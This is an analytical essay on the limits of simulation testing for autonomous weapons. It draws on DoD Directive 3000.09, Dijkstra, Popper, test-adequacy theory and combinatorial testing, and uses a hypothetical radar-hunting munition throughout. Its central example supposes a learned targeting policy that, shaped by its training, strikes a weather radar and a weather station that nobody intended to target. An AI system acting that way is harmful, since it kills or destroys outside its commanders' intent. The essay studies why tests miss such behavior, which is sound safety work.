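# Why finite simulation cannot rule out unanticipated behavior in autonomous weapons

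## What weapons tests are meant to show

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack, as long as it does not need the operator to select and engage targets. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

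Before armed forces field an autonomous weapon, they want evidence that it will attack the targets its commanders intend and nothing else. Much of that evidence comes from computer simulation, which has limits that more computing power does not remove.

### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose a crew launches a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead in its nose toward a marked area of land, where it patrols for 30 minutes and attacks air-defense radars. A receiver detects radio emissions, a camera films their source, and software uses both to steer the aircraft and determine whether it dives or flies on. If it finds no target in that time, it flies to an empty spot and disarms itself. Nobody on the ground approves individual attacks. Real weapons of roughly this kind have existed for decades; Israel's Harpy, which also hunts radars, is probably the best known.

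Under the directive, the munition is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or a discrete group of targets that an operator has already selected, and a general class such as "air-defense radars" is not a discrete group.

The software's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it senses into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand, and they can then read it too. To train a learned policy, they put the software through a very large number of practice flights, usually simulated, score each flight, and let an algorithm adjust the policy's internal numbers to raise the scores. Engineers choose the practice flights and the scoring, but nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the numbers.

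Engineers test the policy in scenarios. A scenario is one fully specified situation: the terrain, the weather, the objects present, and what people and other machines do over time. In one scenario for the munition, a mobile radar stands beside a barn in light rain and transmits for four minutes, and a milk truck drives past in the eleventh minute. If the truck drives past in the twelfth minute instead, that is a different scenario. A run is one execution of the weapon's software in one scenario.

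Testers also need a specification to judge a run against, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never strike outside the patrol area" is a good specification because a program can check it from the position record alone. "Attack only air-defense radars" is less precise, because someone still has to decide whether it covers a radar that friendly troops captured an hour ago, or one on the roof of a hospital. The test oracle is the rule or person that decides whether the events of a run were acceptable, and therefore whether the run passes.

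A weapon's operating conditions are the stated range of places, times, targets and circumstances for which its owners approve it. For the munition, these would include the kind of terrain, the half-hour limit, the class of target and bounds on wind and visibility.

### Malfunctions and unforeseen behavior

A weapon malfunctions when it departs from its design, and sometimes this causes harm. For example, a munition may leave its assigned area because a fin jams, water gets into the receiver, or a programmer typed a plus for a minus. Engineers know what the fin or the program should have done, so they can compare that with what it did. They have long tested for malfunctions by shaking and heating components and counting how often they break.

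An unanticipated behavior is an action of the weapon, such as a choice of target or tactic, that its designers and testers did not foresee and so did not look for. It can occur even when every part, including the software, works as built. Suppose that in the munition's practice flights, the simulated radar crews switched off their sets whenever they noticed something approaching, as real crews often do. Training might then produce a policy that favors any emitter that stops transmitting as the munition approaches. In a real battle, a technician shuts down a weather radar for maintenance just as the munition approaches, and the munition attacks it. The attack follows from the weapon's design, though nobody on the project foresaw it.

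Much unanticipated behavior would do no harm. For example, a policy might keep the munition low behind a ridge, a tactic that no engineer asked for but its owners might welcome. Some wrongful attacks are foreseen, as when a decoy of a familiar type draws the munition onto a bus shelter. Testers should worry most about attacks that are both wrongful and unforeseen, because no one has written a test for them.

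The official terms cover these cases without distinguishing between them. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The definition does not specify a cause. The directive also defines "failure" broadly, listing causes that range from coding errors and jamming to "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The strike on the weather radar is therefore an unintended engagement and, under the directive, also a failure, even though an investigator would find nothing broken.

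### From the simulator to the legal review

A new weapon goes through several overlapping kinds of tests. Simulation starts first and continues alongside the others. In its simplest form, it is entirely software. A program computes the terrain, weather, radar signals and motion of the airframe, feeds the result to the policy, and moves the simulated aircraft according to the policy's commands. Later, engineers may connect the real flight computer or receiver to the simulation.

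In developmental testing, engineers check the weapon against its technical requirements under conditions they control. They might measure how far away the receiver detects a given type of radar, or whether the airframe holds its course in a crosswind. The purpose is to find faults while the engineers are still willing to change the design.

In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the test range allows, while other people play an enemy who hides, jams and deceives. In the United States, a Pentagon office independent of the weapons' developers, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this work on major programs. The office now has far fewer staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2025 reorganization cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with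 hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts included some of the action officers, who assess individual weapon programs. Some of those who remain have more programs to follow, or programs in fields of warfare they do not know well. This matters a good deal for autonomous weapons, because a tester needs some familiarity with the field to suspect a behavior that nobody has described.

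Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to conduct a legal review to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances of its use. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so the review should begin well before the weapon is finished. Lawyers generally read the article as covering the weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. The article does not prescribe a test method or a number of tests, and it does not require a state to publish its conclusions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own rules. The 2023 directive calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and another review before fielding.

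A lawyer can judge whether an ordinary artillery shell is lawful from its blast, fragments and accuracy. Whether a patrolling munition is lawful depends on what its control policy does when a radar is next to a school. The lawyer cannot work that out from a design drawing and has to rely on test results, so the legal opinion will omit any behavior the tests did not reveal.

### Why simulation carries so much of the load

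Cost is the main limit on live testing. An attack run destroys the munition and often the target, and it ties up a range, its crew and its instruments for hours. Danger is almost as important a limit. Nobody will stage a test with real refugees on the road and a live warhead overhead, although such scenarios matter most to the legal review. Outdoor tests can also reveal secrets, because foreign satellites and listening posts can monitor a range, and a realistic copy of an enemy radar shows what its builders know about the original.

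Simulation is also much faster than live testing. A thousand computers that each simulate the half-hour patrol in three minutes would complete 480,000 runs in a day. A range that can manage ten live flights a day would need about 130 years to match that. Simulation is especially appealing for a learned policy because its developers probably trained it in a simulator and so already have one. Each time they retrain the policy, they in effect create a new one to which the old test results no longer directly apply, but they can repeat all the simulated runs in about a day.

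Armed forces also feel pressure to hurry. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) records that the Pentagon regards modernized testing as crucial to getting new equipment to troops faster. The deadlines have since tightened. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo dated November 30, 2026, that gives a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotic weapons until October 1, 2027, to begin operating. The headquarters' approved mission includes rapidly building unmanned capabilities on a large scale. A program manager on that schedule will find it much easier to buy more simulation than more range time.

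### What Directive 3000.09 asked of testing

The January 2023 text of the directive says that testing, training and doctrine should give "sufficient confidence" of three things. The weapon should function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. It should complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it should break off or get further input from the operator. It should also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines "minimize" here as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient" or "acceptable", but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

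To reach that confidence, a weapon must go through verification (checking that the system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does what its users need), and realistic developmental and operational testing. The 2023 text explicitly states that this includes "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It does not specify how to do this analysis, which is the difficult part.

After the first round of operational trials, developers must retest the software whenever they change it to make sure that safety features have not degraded, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. They must also look for and test new operating states, meaning new combinations of the variables that describe the system's status.

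Most autonomous weapons outside a few defensive and non-lethal categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver for urgent military need. The patrolling munition would need both approvals because it carries a warhead and searches for radars without supervision, while the main exemptions cover weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with an operator watching.

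Before a system is fielded, tests must have shown that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors" that come to light in later operations. The officials who drafted this condition evidently expected some behaviors to get past the tests. Practice may also fall short of the written rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's October 2026 report on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

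The 2023 directive may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a new review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*), so the update was due around September 3. No public report of a new text had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity, so it is unknown what a new version would require of testing.

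In the memorandum, the White House calls for AI systems for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous testing to back this up. It also calls for standardized methods for testing and evaluating them within 120 days, though officials may classify some of these methods. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The munition would therefore have to behave acceptably in places and weather it was not approved for, which would give testers even more scenarios to think of. In the same memorandum, the White House tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting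 American troops, and whether 90 days left time for enough analysis.

### The claim

Suppose the munition's developers have followed the 2023 rules in good faith. They have trained the policy, run it through many scenarios, flown it on a range and found no problems. Someone then tells the officials who must approve the weapon, "We ran N scenarios and saw no unintended attack, so there is none to fear."

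The first two parts of that sentence report the results of computer simulations and may be true. The last part covers every scenario the munition could meet within its operating conditions, far more than anyone could run, and it concerns real radars and trucks, while the evidence comes from simulated ones. The 2023 directive required less. "Sufficient confidence" that failures are acceptably rare is a weaker claim than "none to fear", and reviewers can honestly make it only for the conditions that testers examined, with the assumptions behind the tests written down.

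## Why one run can reveal a behavior but passing runs cannot exclude it

Let B be the patrolling munition diving on an emitter that is not an air-defense radar. "The weapon sometimes does B" is an existential claim, meaning that the weapon does B in at least one scenario within its operating conditions. "The weapon never does B" is a universal claim, because it covers every scenario within those conditions. Each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true.

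If the munition dives on a weather radar in run 212, that run proves that the weapon sometimes does this, and no number of good runs can change that. If it passes all 480,000 runs in a day of simulation, its developers have proved that it passes in those 480,000 scenarios, but not in any others.

Suppose one policy never does B, and a second is identical except that it dives on any emitter that goes silent while the munition is between 400 and 500 meters away. If no emitter in the tested scenarios goes silent at that range, the two policies produce identical test records. The developers then cannot tell from the records which policy they have, no matter how they analyze them. Someone could construct such a pair for any list of scenarios that leaves some out.

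A single run reveals a dangerous behavior only if the test oracle, the check that decides whether a run passes, detects it. An oracle that checks only where the warhead lands will pass a run in which the munition circles a hospital at a height of 30 meters for ten minutes and then hits a real radar. Unanticipated behavior is especially easy to miss in this way. The claim that there is no such behavior to fear covers every possible behavior as well as every scenario, and some of the passing runs may already contain a dangerous one.

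### Dijkstra's multiplier and Popper's swans

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Checking the circuit completely would require trying all 2^54 pairs of numbers, or about 18 million billion, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible share of these multiplications in its working life, but it had to get all of them right because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..."

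Dijkstra presented this remark as a corollary of an argument about black boxes, which a tester knows only by their inputs and outputs, though people often quote it as if it applied to all testing. His remedy was to use the program's internal structure to show that it is correct. This is hard to do for a learned policy, which remains close to a black box even for engineers who can read every number in it.

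The philosopher Karl Popper made the underlying point about scientific theories in 1934. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that we are not justified in concluding that all swans are white, however many white swans we have seen. A single black swan refutes the claim by deduction, because if all swans were white, that one would be too. Popper called this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying, and traced it to the logical form of universal statements, which observations can contradict but never establish.

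Popper conceded that people can always evade a refutation, for example by adding a hypothesis or changing a definition. Weapons developers have similar options. They can blame a simulator glitch for the munition's dive on the weather radar, which they should be able to check by replaying the run. They can also rewrite the operating conditions to exclude areas with weather radars. That may be sensible if commanders really will keep the munition out of those areas, but it narrows the developers' original claim.

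Finite testing can still rule out a behavior when testers run every scenario, know which scenarios the software treats alike, or know how fast its behavior can change as the scenario varies.

### Running every scenario

If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, testers can prove it correct by trying them all, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Faster computers have since made this feasible even for Dijkstra's multiplier. A machine that tests a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand of them would take about five hours.

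Small parts of the munition can also be tested exhaustively. Suppose the logic that arms the warhead takes ten yes-or-no signals, such as whether the aircraft is inside the patrol area and whether the half hour has run out, and does not store earlier signals. It has 1,024 possible inputs, and a tester can run all of them in under a second. If none of them arms the warhead outside the patrol area, the logic will never do so, provided the hardware works and the signals are accurate. If the logic does store earlier signals, the tester has to try every possible sequence of signals, and there are far more of those. Nobody can test the whole munition this way, because every possible timing of every passing truck is a separate scenario.

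### Testing one scenario from each class

Testers could skip most scenarios if they knew which ones the weapon treats alike. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. The theorem concerns the criterion testers use to decide whether a set of tests is thorough enough. A simple criterion would be to include at least one scenario for each type of terrain.

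Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties of a criterion for selecting tests, and *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) states them in logical notation. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for any error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion would expose that error.

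Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program contained an error, it would fail at least one test set that satisfies the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is reliable. But the program passed one of these sets, so it contains no error.

Matthew Geller's 1970s paper *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness* gives a toy example. A program sets Y to 1 if X is greater than zero, and to 0 otherwise. X can take infinitely many values, but testing X = 1 and X = 0 is enough, because anyone who reads the program can prove that it treats every positive number as it treats 1 and every other number as it treats 0. Geller acknowledges that a simple proof could also show the program is correct without any tests.

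Most of the work in this method is proving that the classes are right. Bougé therefore treats testing as a special case of proving, in which someone first shows that the criterion is good enough and then runs the tests. His "uniformity hypothesis" is the assumption that if a program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all correctly. Testers have to assume or prove this hypothesis, because the runs cannot show that it is true.

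Testers of the munition might sort scenarios by terrain, weather and number of vehicles, and run one from each combination. But the policy's behavior may depend on features these categories leave out. The policy that attacked the weather radar was responding to whether an emitter fell silent as the munition approached. Two scenarios labeled "farmland, light rain, one truck" could differ in that respect, so a pass in one would be no evidence about the other.

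Testers can also try to build classes from the program's code, for instance by running every statement or every path. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that this is usually not enough. One reason, Geller explains, is that if the programmer forgot about a special kind of input, there is no code for it, so tests chosen to cover the code will not detect the omission. Code coverage is even less informative for a typical learned policy, because the policy performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single run executes nearly all of the code.

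*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, summarizes further difficulties that later researchers found. William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand showed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties, so having only one does not make a criterion good. For example, a criterion that selects only scenarios with clear skies and a lone radar could be reliable, because the munition passes every such test set, and still miss every error that matters. A program manager whose tests give the same result month after month may be seeing only this kind of reliability.

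### Limiting how fast behavior can change

If a small change in a scenario can only cause a small change in what the weapon does, a run also provides evidence about nearby scenarios. Suppose the munition flies past a village, and its safety score is how many meters it stays outside the village boundary. Any score above zero is safe. Engineers run the flight with crosswinds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 meters per second, and the lowest score in these 11 runs is 40. Every crosswind in the range is within 0.5 meters per second of one they tested.

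Suppose the engineers also know, from the aerodynamics of the aircraft and the design of its autopilot, that each meter per second of wind changes the score by at most 30. Moving half a meter per second away from a tested wind can then lower the score by at most 15, so the eleven runs and this limit are enough to prove that the score is at least 25 at every crosswind from 0 to 10 meters per second.

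The general rule uses three quantities. The score is at least m at every tested point, every scenario lies within distance r of a tested point, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The score in any scenario is then at least

m − L × r

If L × r is less than m, this number is positive and the weapon is safe in every scenario, tested or not. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. A larger L requires more closely spaced tests. With an L of 100 in the village example, the score could fall by 50 between tested winds, and the proof would fail. Testing every half meter per second would take 21 runs and limit the fall to 25. That would restore the proof as long as none of the new runs scored below 40.

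The engineers can't determine L from the runs alone. Comparing neighboring runs gives the steepest average change between tested points, but the score could dip sharply and recover between two of them. The engineers need an independent reason to believe it doesn't.

Often no finite L exists, because the software contains thresholds. Suppose the munition dives when its software computes a confidence above 90% that it has found an air-defense radar. In light rain, the software computes 89.9% for a weather radar, and the munition flies on. When the rain eases very slightly, the confidence rises to 90.1%, and the munition destroys a weather station. If the score measures the harm done, it jumps at the threshold however small the change in the rain, so no finite L can bound the jump.

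In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded from this feature of digital systems that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". They observed that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than excessive stress of some identifiable kind. An engineer who knows that a bridge holds a 20-ton truck can infer that it will hold a similar 10-ton truck, but a tester generally cannot make this kind of inference about software.

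That conclusion is a little too strong for some learned policies. Testers could score the software's confidence instead of the final outcome, and measure how far it stays below 90%. Many learned policies compute this confidence through layers of arithmetic without any jumps, so a finite L does exist. But the L that engineers can prove is often too large to be useful. One simple method multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can magnify a difference in its input. With ten layers that can each magnify a difference fivefold, the product is nearly 10 million, and the tests would have to be impractically close together. The true L may be much smaller, but a proof can only use a bound that someone has established.

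Testers also need a sensible way to measure the distance between scenarios. This is easy for wind speeds, but it's much less clear how different a barn is from a clinic, or a milk truck from an ambulance.

### Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle

Readers who have studied computer science may expect the argument to rest on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. This does not rule out proving that a particular autonomous weapon will not do B.

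The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out an answer about the one program engineers need to check. Geller's toy program shows that some answers are easy to find. Howden's result about test criteria also concerns methods meant to work for programs in general, so it doesn't rule out a good criterion for one program that engineers understand well.

The theorem is also about idealized programs with unlimited memory and running time, and the munition has neither. It flies for 30 minutes with a fixed amount of memory, and its sensor readings have a fixed number of digits. The simulator is also a digital program, so it can produce only finitely many scenarios of that length. Running all of them would therefore decide whether the munition ever does B in the simulator.

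The list is far too long for anyone to do this. Software that takes 50 readings a second takes 90,000 in one patrol. Even if each reading were just a yes or no, there would be 2^90,000 possible sequences, a number with about 27,000 digits. Testers also lack the knowledge that would let them skip most of the list, such as trustworthy classes or a small L. This diagnosis is more hopeful than one based on Rice's theorem, because engineers can sometimes get that knowledge by designing simpler software or by proving things about it mathematically.

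### The comparison with science

A defender of the munition could object that this standard would invalidate all empirical science. Nobody has checked the conservation of energy in every galaxy or tested a new drug on every future patient, yet people still rely on physics and take medicine.

The objection is right that the same asymmetry applies to science. Popper warned, in a passage reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), that anyone who insists on strict proof in the empirical sciences will never learn from experience. But scientists respond to the asymmetry by making weaker claims. Popper calls a theory that has withstood severe tests "corroborated", meaning there is no reason to discard it for the time being. Similarly, a drug trial can support the claim that a side effect is rare, but researchers would not report from it that no patient will ever have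 it.

Popper would not even have said that passing tests makes a theory probable. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that scientific statements can only reach degrees of probability between truth and falsity. Popper replied that assigning such a degree would require a principle of induction, which would need another principle to justify it, and so on without end. Engineers who put a number on a weapon's failure rate are closer to Reichenbach. In practice, they avoid the regress by stating their assumptions, such as how they drew the scenarios, and accepting that the number is only as reliable as those assumptions. If tests show no unintended attack, neither philosopher's view supports concluding that none can occur.

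Physicists also have better grounds than weapons testers for generalizing from a few experiments. They have simple laws that have survived attempts to refute them in very different settings, and theories that give reasons to expect those laws to hold elsewhere. Developers of a learned policy rarely have comparable reasons to expect it to act in untested scenarios as it did in tested ones.

Popper described science as a game without end, in which anyone who declares a statement finally verified "retires from the game". Officials who approve weapons can't test forever, so at some point they have to act on the evidence they have. They can reasonably act on a graded claim, such as that unintended attacks are rarer than a stated rate in scenarios of a stated kind. How much passing runs should raise their confidence in such a claim depends on how many runs there were and how the testers chose them.

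## How the number of possible scenarios grows

If the developers could run every scenario, they would not need graded claims. They can do this for a short list of conditions that stay the same throughout a patrol. Suppose they pick 15 conditions that might affect the munition's behavior, such as wind speed, rain, the type of radar and the number of trucks nearby, and give each condition five values. Wind speed, for example, could be 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 meters per second. Two of these conditions have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and three have 125. In general, k conditions with v values each give

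v^k

scenarios. For the munition this is 5^15, or about 30.5 billion.

Suppose the developers also have a simulator that finishes a patrol in one second, and 10,000 computers to run it on. They would get through the whole list in about 35 days. A large weapons program could afford that, and the developers would then know how the munition acts in every scenario on the list, at least in the simulator. They would have to start again each time they retrained the policy. They also couldn't add many conditions, because five more would raise the time to about 300 years.

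### An enemy who responds

So far, nobody in these scenarios reacts to the munition, as a real radar crew would. Suppose that at each of ten moments during the patrol, the crew can keep transmitting, switch off, turn on a decoy or drive away. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of responses. Any of them can occur with any of the 30.5 billion combinations of fixed conditions, so the number of scenarios grows about a million-fold, to 3.2 × 10^16. The same 10,000 computers would need about 100,000 years to simulate them all.

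Ten moments in half an hour is one every three minutes, which is slow for a crew under attack. With a choice every 90 seconds, the number of sequences grows by another factor of a million, and the time rises to about 100 billion years.

The list doesn't get any longer if the crew bases its choices on what the munition does, as a good crew would. If the munition's software always does the same thing in the same situation, then under fixed conditions any plan the crew follows produces just one of the listed sequences.

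### Several munitions and finer steps

Suppose the crew faces two munitions and can respond to each separately. Suppose also that five of the 15 conditions describe the munition itself, such as its launch point and the state of its receiver. With ten moments of choice, the second munition multiplies the number of scenarios by 5^5 × 4^10, or about 3.3 billion. Simulating them all would take roughly 24,000 times the age of the universe.

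If the munitions ignored each other, developers could test each one alone, and the times would add instead of multiplying. But munitions that share an area may react to each other. One might arrive at a radar that another has just destroyed, then dive on the nearest emitter still transmitting. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi et al., 2026) gives a similar example with self-driving cars. In simulation, an autonomous car avoids another car that follows a preset course. When a second autonomous car replaces that car, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each changes its path in response to the other. Tests with only one autonomous car would miss this collision.

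The five values per condition are also very coarse. Wind speed, for example, varies continuously, but the simulation tests it only in steps of four meters per second. If the developers halve every step, each condition has about ten values instead of five, and the list of scenarios becomes 2^15, or 32,768, times as long. Running it would take about 3,200 years instead of 35 days, still without an enemy who responds. Even the finer steps could miss a behavior that depends on a threshold, like the attack on the weather station when the rain eased slightly.

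### The Pentagon's count

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that testers may have to vary. Ten concern the weather, including humidity, sun angle and visibility. Eight concern terrain, and seven concern background and clutter, such as pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic. Enemies add a "myriad" of further factors, and friendly forces add more. All of these can vary in quantity, distance and timing. The guidebook estimates that the total could easily reach "billions to trillions of combinations".

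That figure is probably too low. Even without counting the enemy's actions, the 25 factors for weather, terrain and clutter would have about 850 billion combinations if each had only three values, and about 300 quadrillion if each had five.

The guidebook uses "coverage" to mean the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. It distinguishes this from code coverage, which it says does not necessarily show that tests of the whole system are adequate. On a project page, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) describes statistical and structural measures, including code coverage, as "terribly inadequate" for many problems in assuring autonomous systems. In slides for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak concluded that testers should instead measure coverage of input combinations and sequences.

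The guidebook correctly says that the number of possible interactions between the system and the world is "unmanageably large", which effectively prohibits comprehensive testing. Another passage contradicts this, claiming that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases. The guidebook also mentions running trillions of scenarios in fast simulation. This is realistic, since 10,000 computers could run a trillion patrols in about three years at one second per patrol. But a trillion patrols would cover only one in 32,000 of the possible scenarios for a single munition and an enemy with ten choices.

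The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to begin with large batches of simulations on single components, such as the target detector and its camera, and to use the results to decide which conditions deserve more accurate and expensive tests. Starting with components saves a great deal of work, because each has fewer inputs than a whole weapon. According to the guidebook, tests in which the AI is already known to fail, or to succeed easily, yield little useful evidence. Skipping the conditions that seem easy is risky, however, because behavior that nobody foresaw could well occur in them.

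Defense Department rules also require testers to use statistical methods such as design of experiments, in which they choose a small set of conditions that reveals as much as possible about each factor's effect. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, warn that such methods cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system because the range of possible situations is too large, complex, and nonlinear.

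### Covering arrays

Software testers can also shorten the list by making sure that every combination of any two conditions, or any three, appears in at least one run, instead of running every combination of all the conditions. Such a set of runs is called a covering array.

Take three yes-or-no conditions: rain, a truck nearby and a decoy. They have eight combinations, but four runs are enough to cover every pair:

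| Run | Rain | Truck | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. If the munition misbehaves whenever a truck and a decoy are both present, run 2 will reveal it, but if it misbehaves only when all three conditions hold, none of these runs will reveal it.

The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly because each test covers many combinations at once. A test with 15 conditions contains 105 pairs and 5,005 groups of six. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives a set of 13 tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of values for any three of ten on-off settings. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests.

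For the munition, covering every pair takes at least 25 runs, because any two conditions have 25 combinations and each run contains only one of them. Covering every group of six takes at least 5^6 = 15,625 runs. The real numbers are higher, since runs can't be arranged to avoid all repetition. For groups of t conditions, the number of runs in a covering array grows in proportion to

v^t × log k

Suppose the developers needed ten times the minimum for groups of six, or about 156,000 runs. The slower simulator described earlier, which takes three minutes per patrol, would finish these in about eight hours on a thousand computers, so the developers would not need the fast one.

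Covering arrays help just as much with the enemy's choices. The developers can treat the ten moments as ten more conditions, which raises k from 15 to 25. The full list grows a million-fold, but according to the formula the covering array grows by only about a fifth, because the logarithm grows slowly.

However, the array omits most larger combinations. Any eight of the original conditions have 390,625 combinations of values, so 156,000 runs must leave out at least 60% of them. If the munition attacks a weather station only when eight conditions coincide, the developers could easily run the whole array and see nothing wrong. They also still assume that the munition behaves the same way at all wind speeds near a tested value, which is Bougé's uniformity hypothesis.

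Makers of self-driving cars face the same rapid growth in possible scenarios, and researchers there have also turned to combinatorial testing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone technique for managing that growth. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated drives is adequate, includes a score for how many pairs of features the drives cover, on the grounds that failures often arise when context and behavior interact.

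### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Covering arrays are only as good as the guess about how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. Richard Kuhn and others at NIST have tried to replace the guess with data. They and other researchers went through records of real software failures and counted how many factors had to take particular values for each failure to occur. For example, a router that fails only with a particular protocol and heavy traffic has a two-factor failure.

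Kuhn and colleagues collected the results in their 2010 guide. Each number below is the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
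| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing every pair of values would have missed only 3% of the medical device failures but 38% of the network security failures. No failure in any of the systems took more than six factors to trigger. If that held for all software, a covering array for groups of six would catch every failure, as long as testers had listed the right factors and values.

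Kuhn and two colleagues call this pattern the "interaction rule" on NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (last updated in 2024). They describe testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualifier "(within reason!)", and acknowledge that it does not guarantee finding all defects.

The evidence has gaps. The medical device figures come from 109 recalls, because the other 233 recalls of software-controlled devices lacked enough detail to count the factors. In the collision avoidance study, researchers planted the errors themselves. More importantly, the other studies could only count failures that someone had noticed and reported. A failure that needs ten factors to coincide will rarely occur, so it is less likely to appear in the records. Kuhn and his coauthors suggest that as developers fix the easy failures, those that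 remain may involve more variables.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which reported the NASA figures from 329 error reports, says that nobody can know in advance how many factors it will take to trigger every fault in a system. It also warns that the approach may work less well for real-time software, or for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events. The munition's software fits both descriptions. A behavior that appears only after the radar crew has made a particular series of ten choices depends on at least ten factors.

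### Whether the finding holds for learned policies

A plausible reason ordinary software fails this way is that most branches in its code, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, do this", depend on only a few variables. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer. A fault inside such a branch shows up whenever those variables have values that meet the branch's condition.

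A typical neural network has no branches of this kind. It computes each output by arithmetic on all its inputs, so the usual explanation for the interaction rule doesn't apply, though the rule might still be roughly true. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) set out to test the equivalent hypothesis for machine learning, that a model's predictions often depend on interactions among only a few features. Even if this hypothesis is correct, it isn't enough for the munition's developers, because they are looking for the exceptions.

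It's also unclear what should count as a factor. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and nobody can build a useful covering array from them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several substitutes. Some researchers cover combinations of activity among the network's neurons, which can take a lot of computing for a large model. Others combine labeled objects into composite images, or divide a compressed description of the images into regions and cover combinations of those regions.

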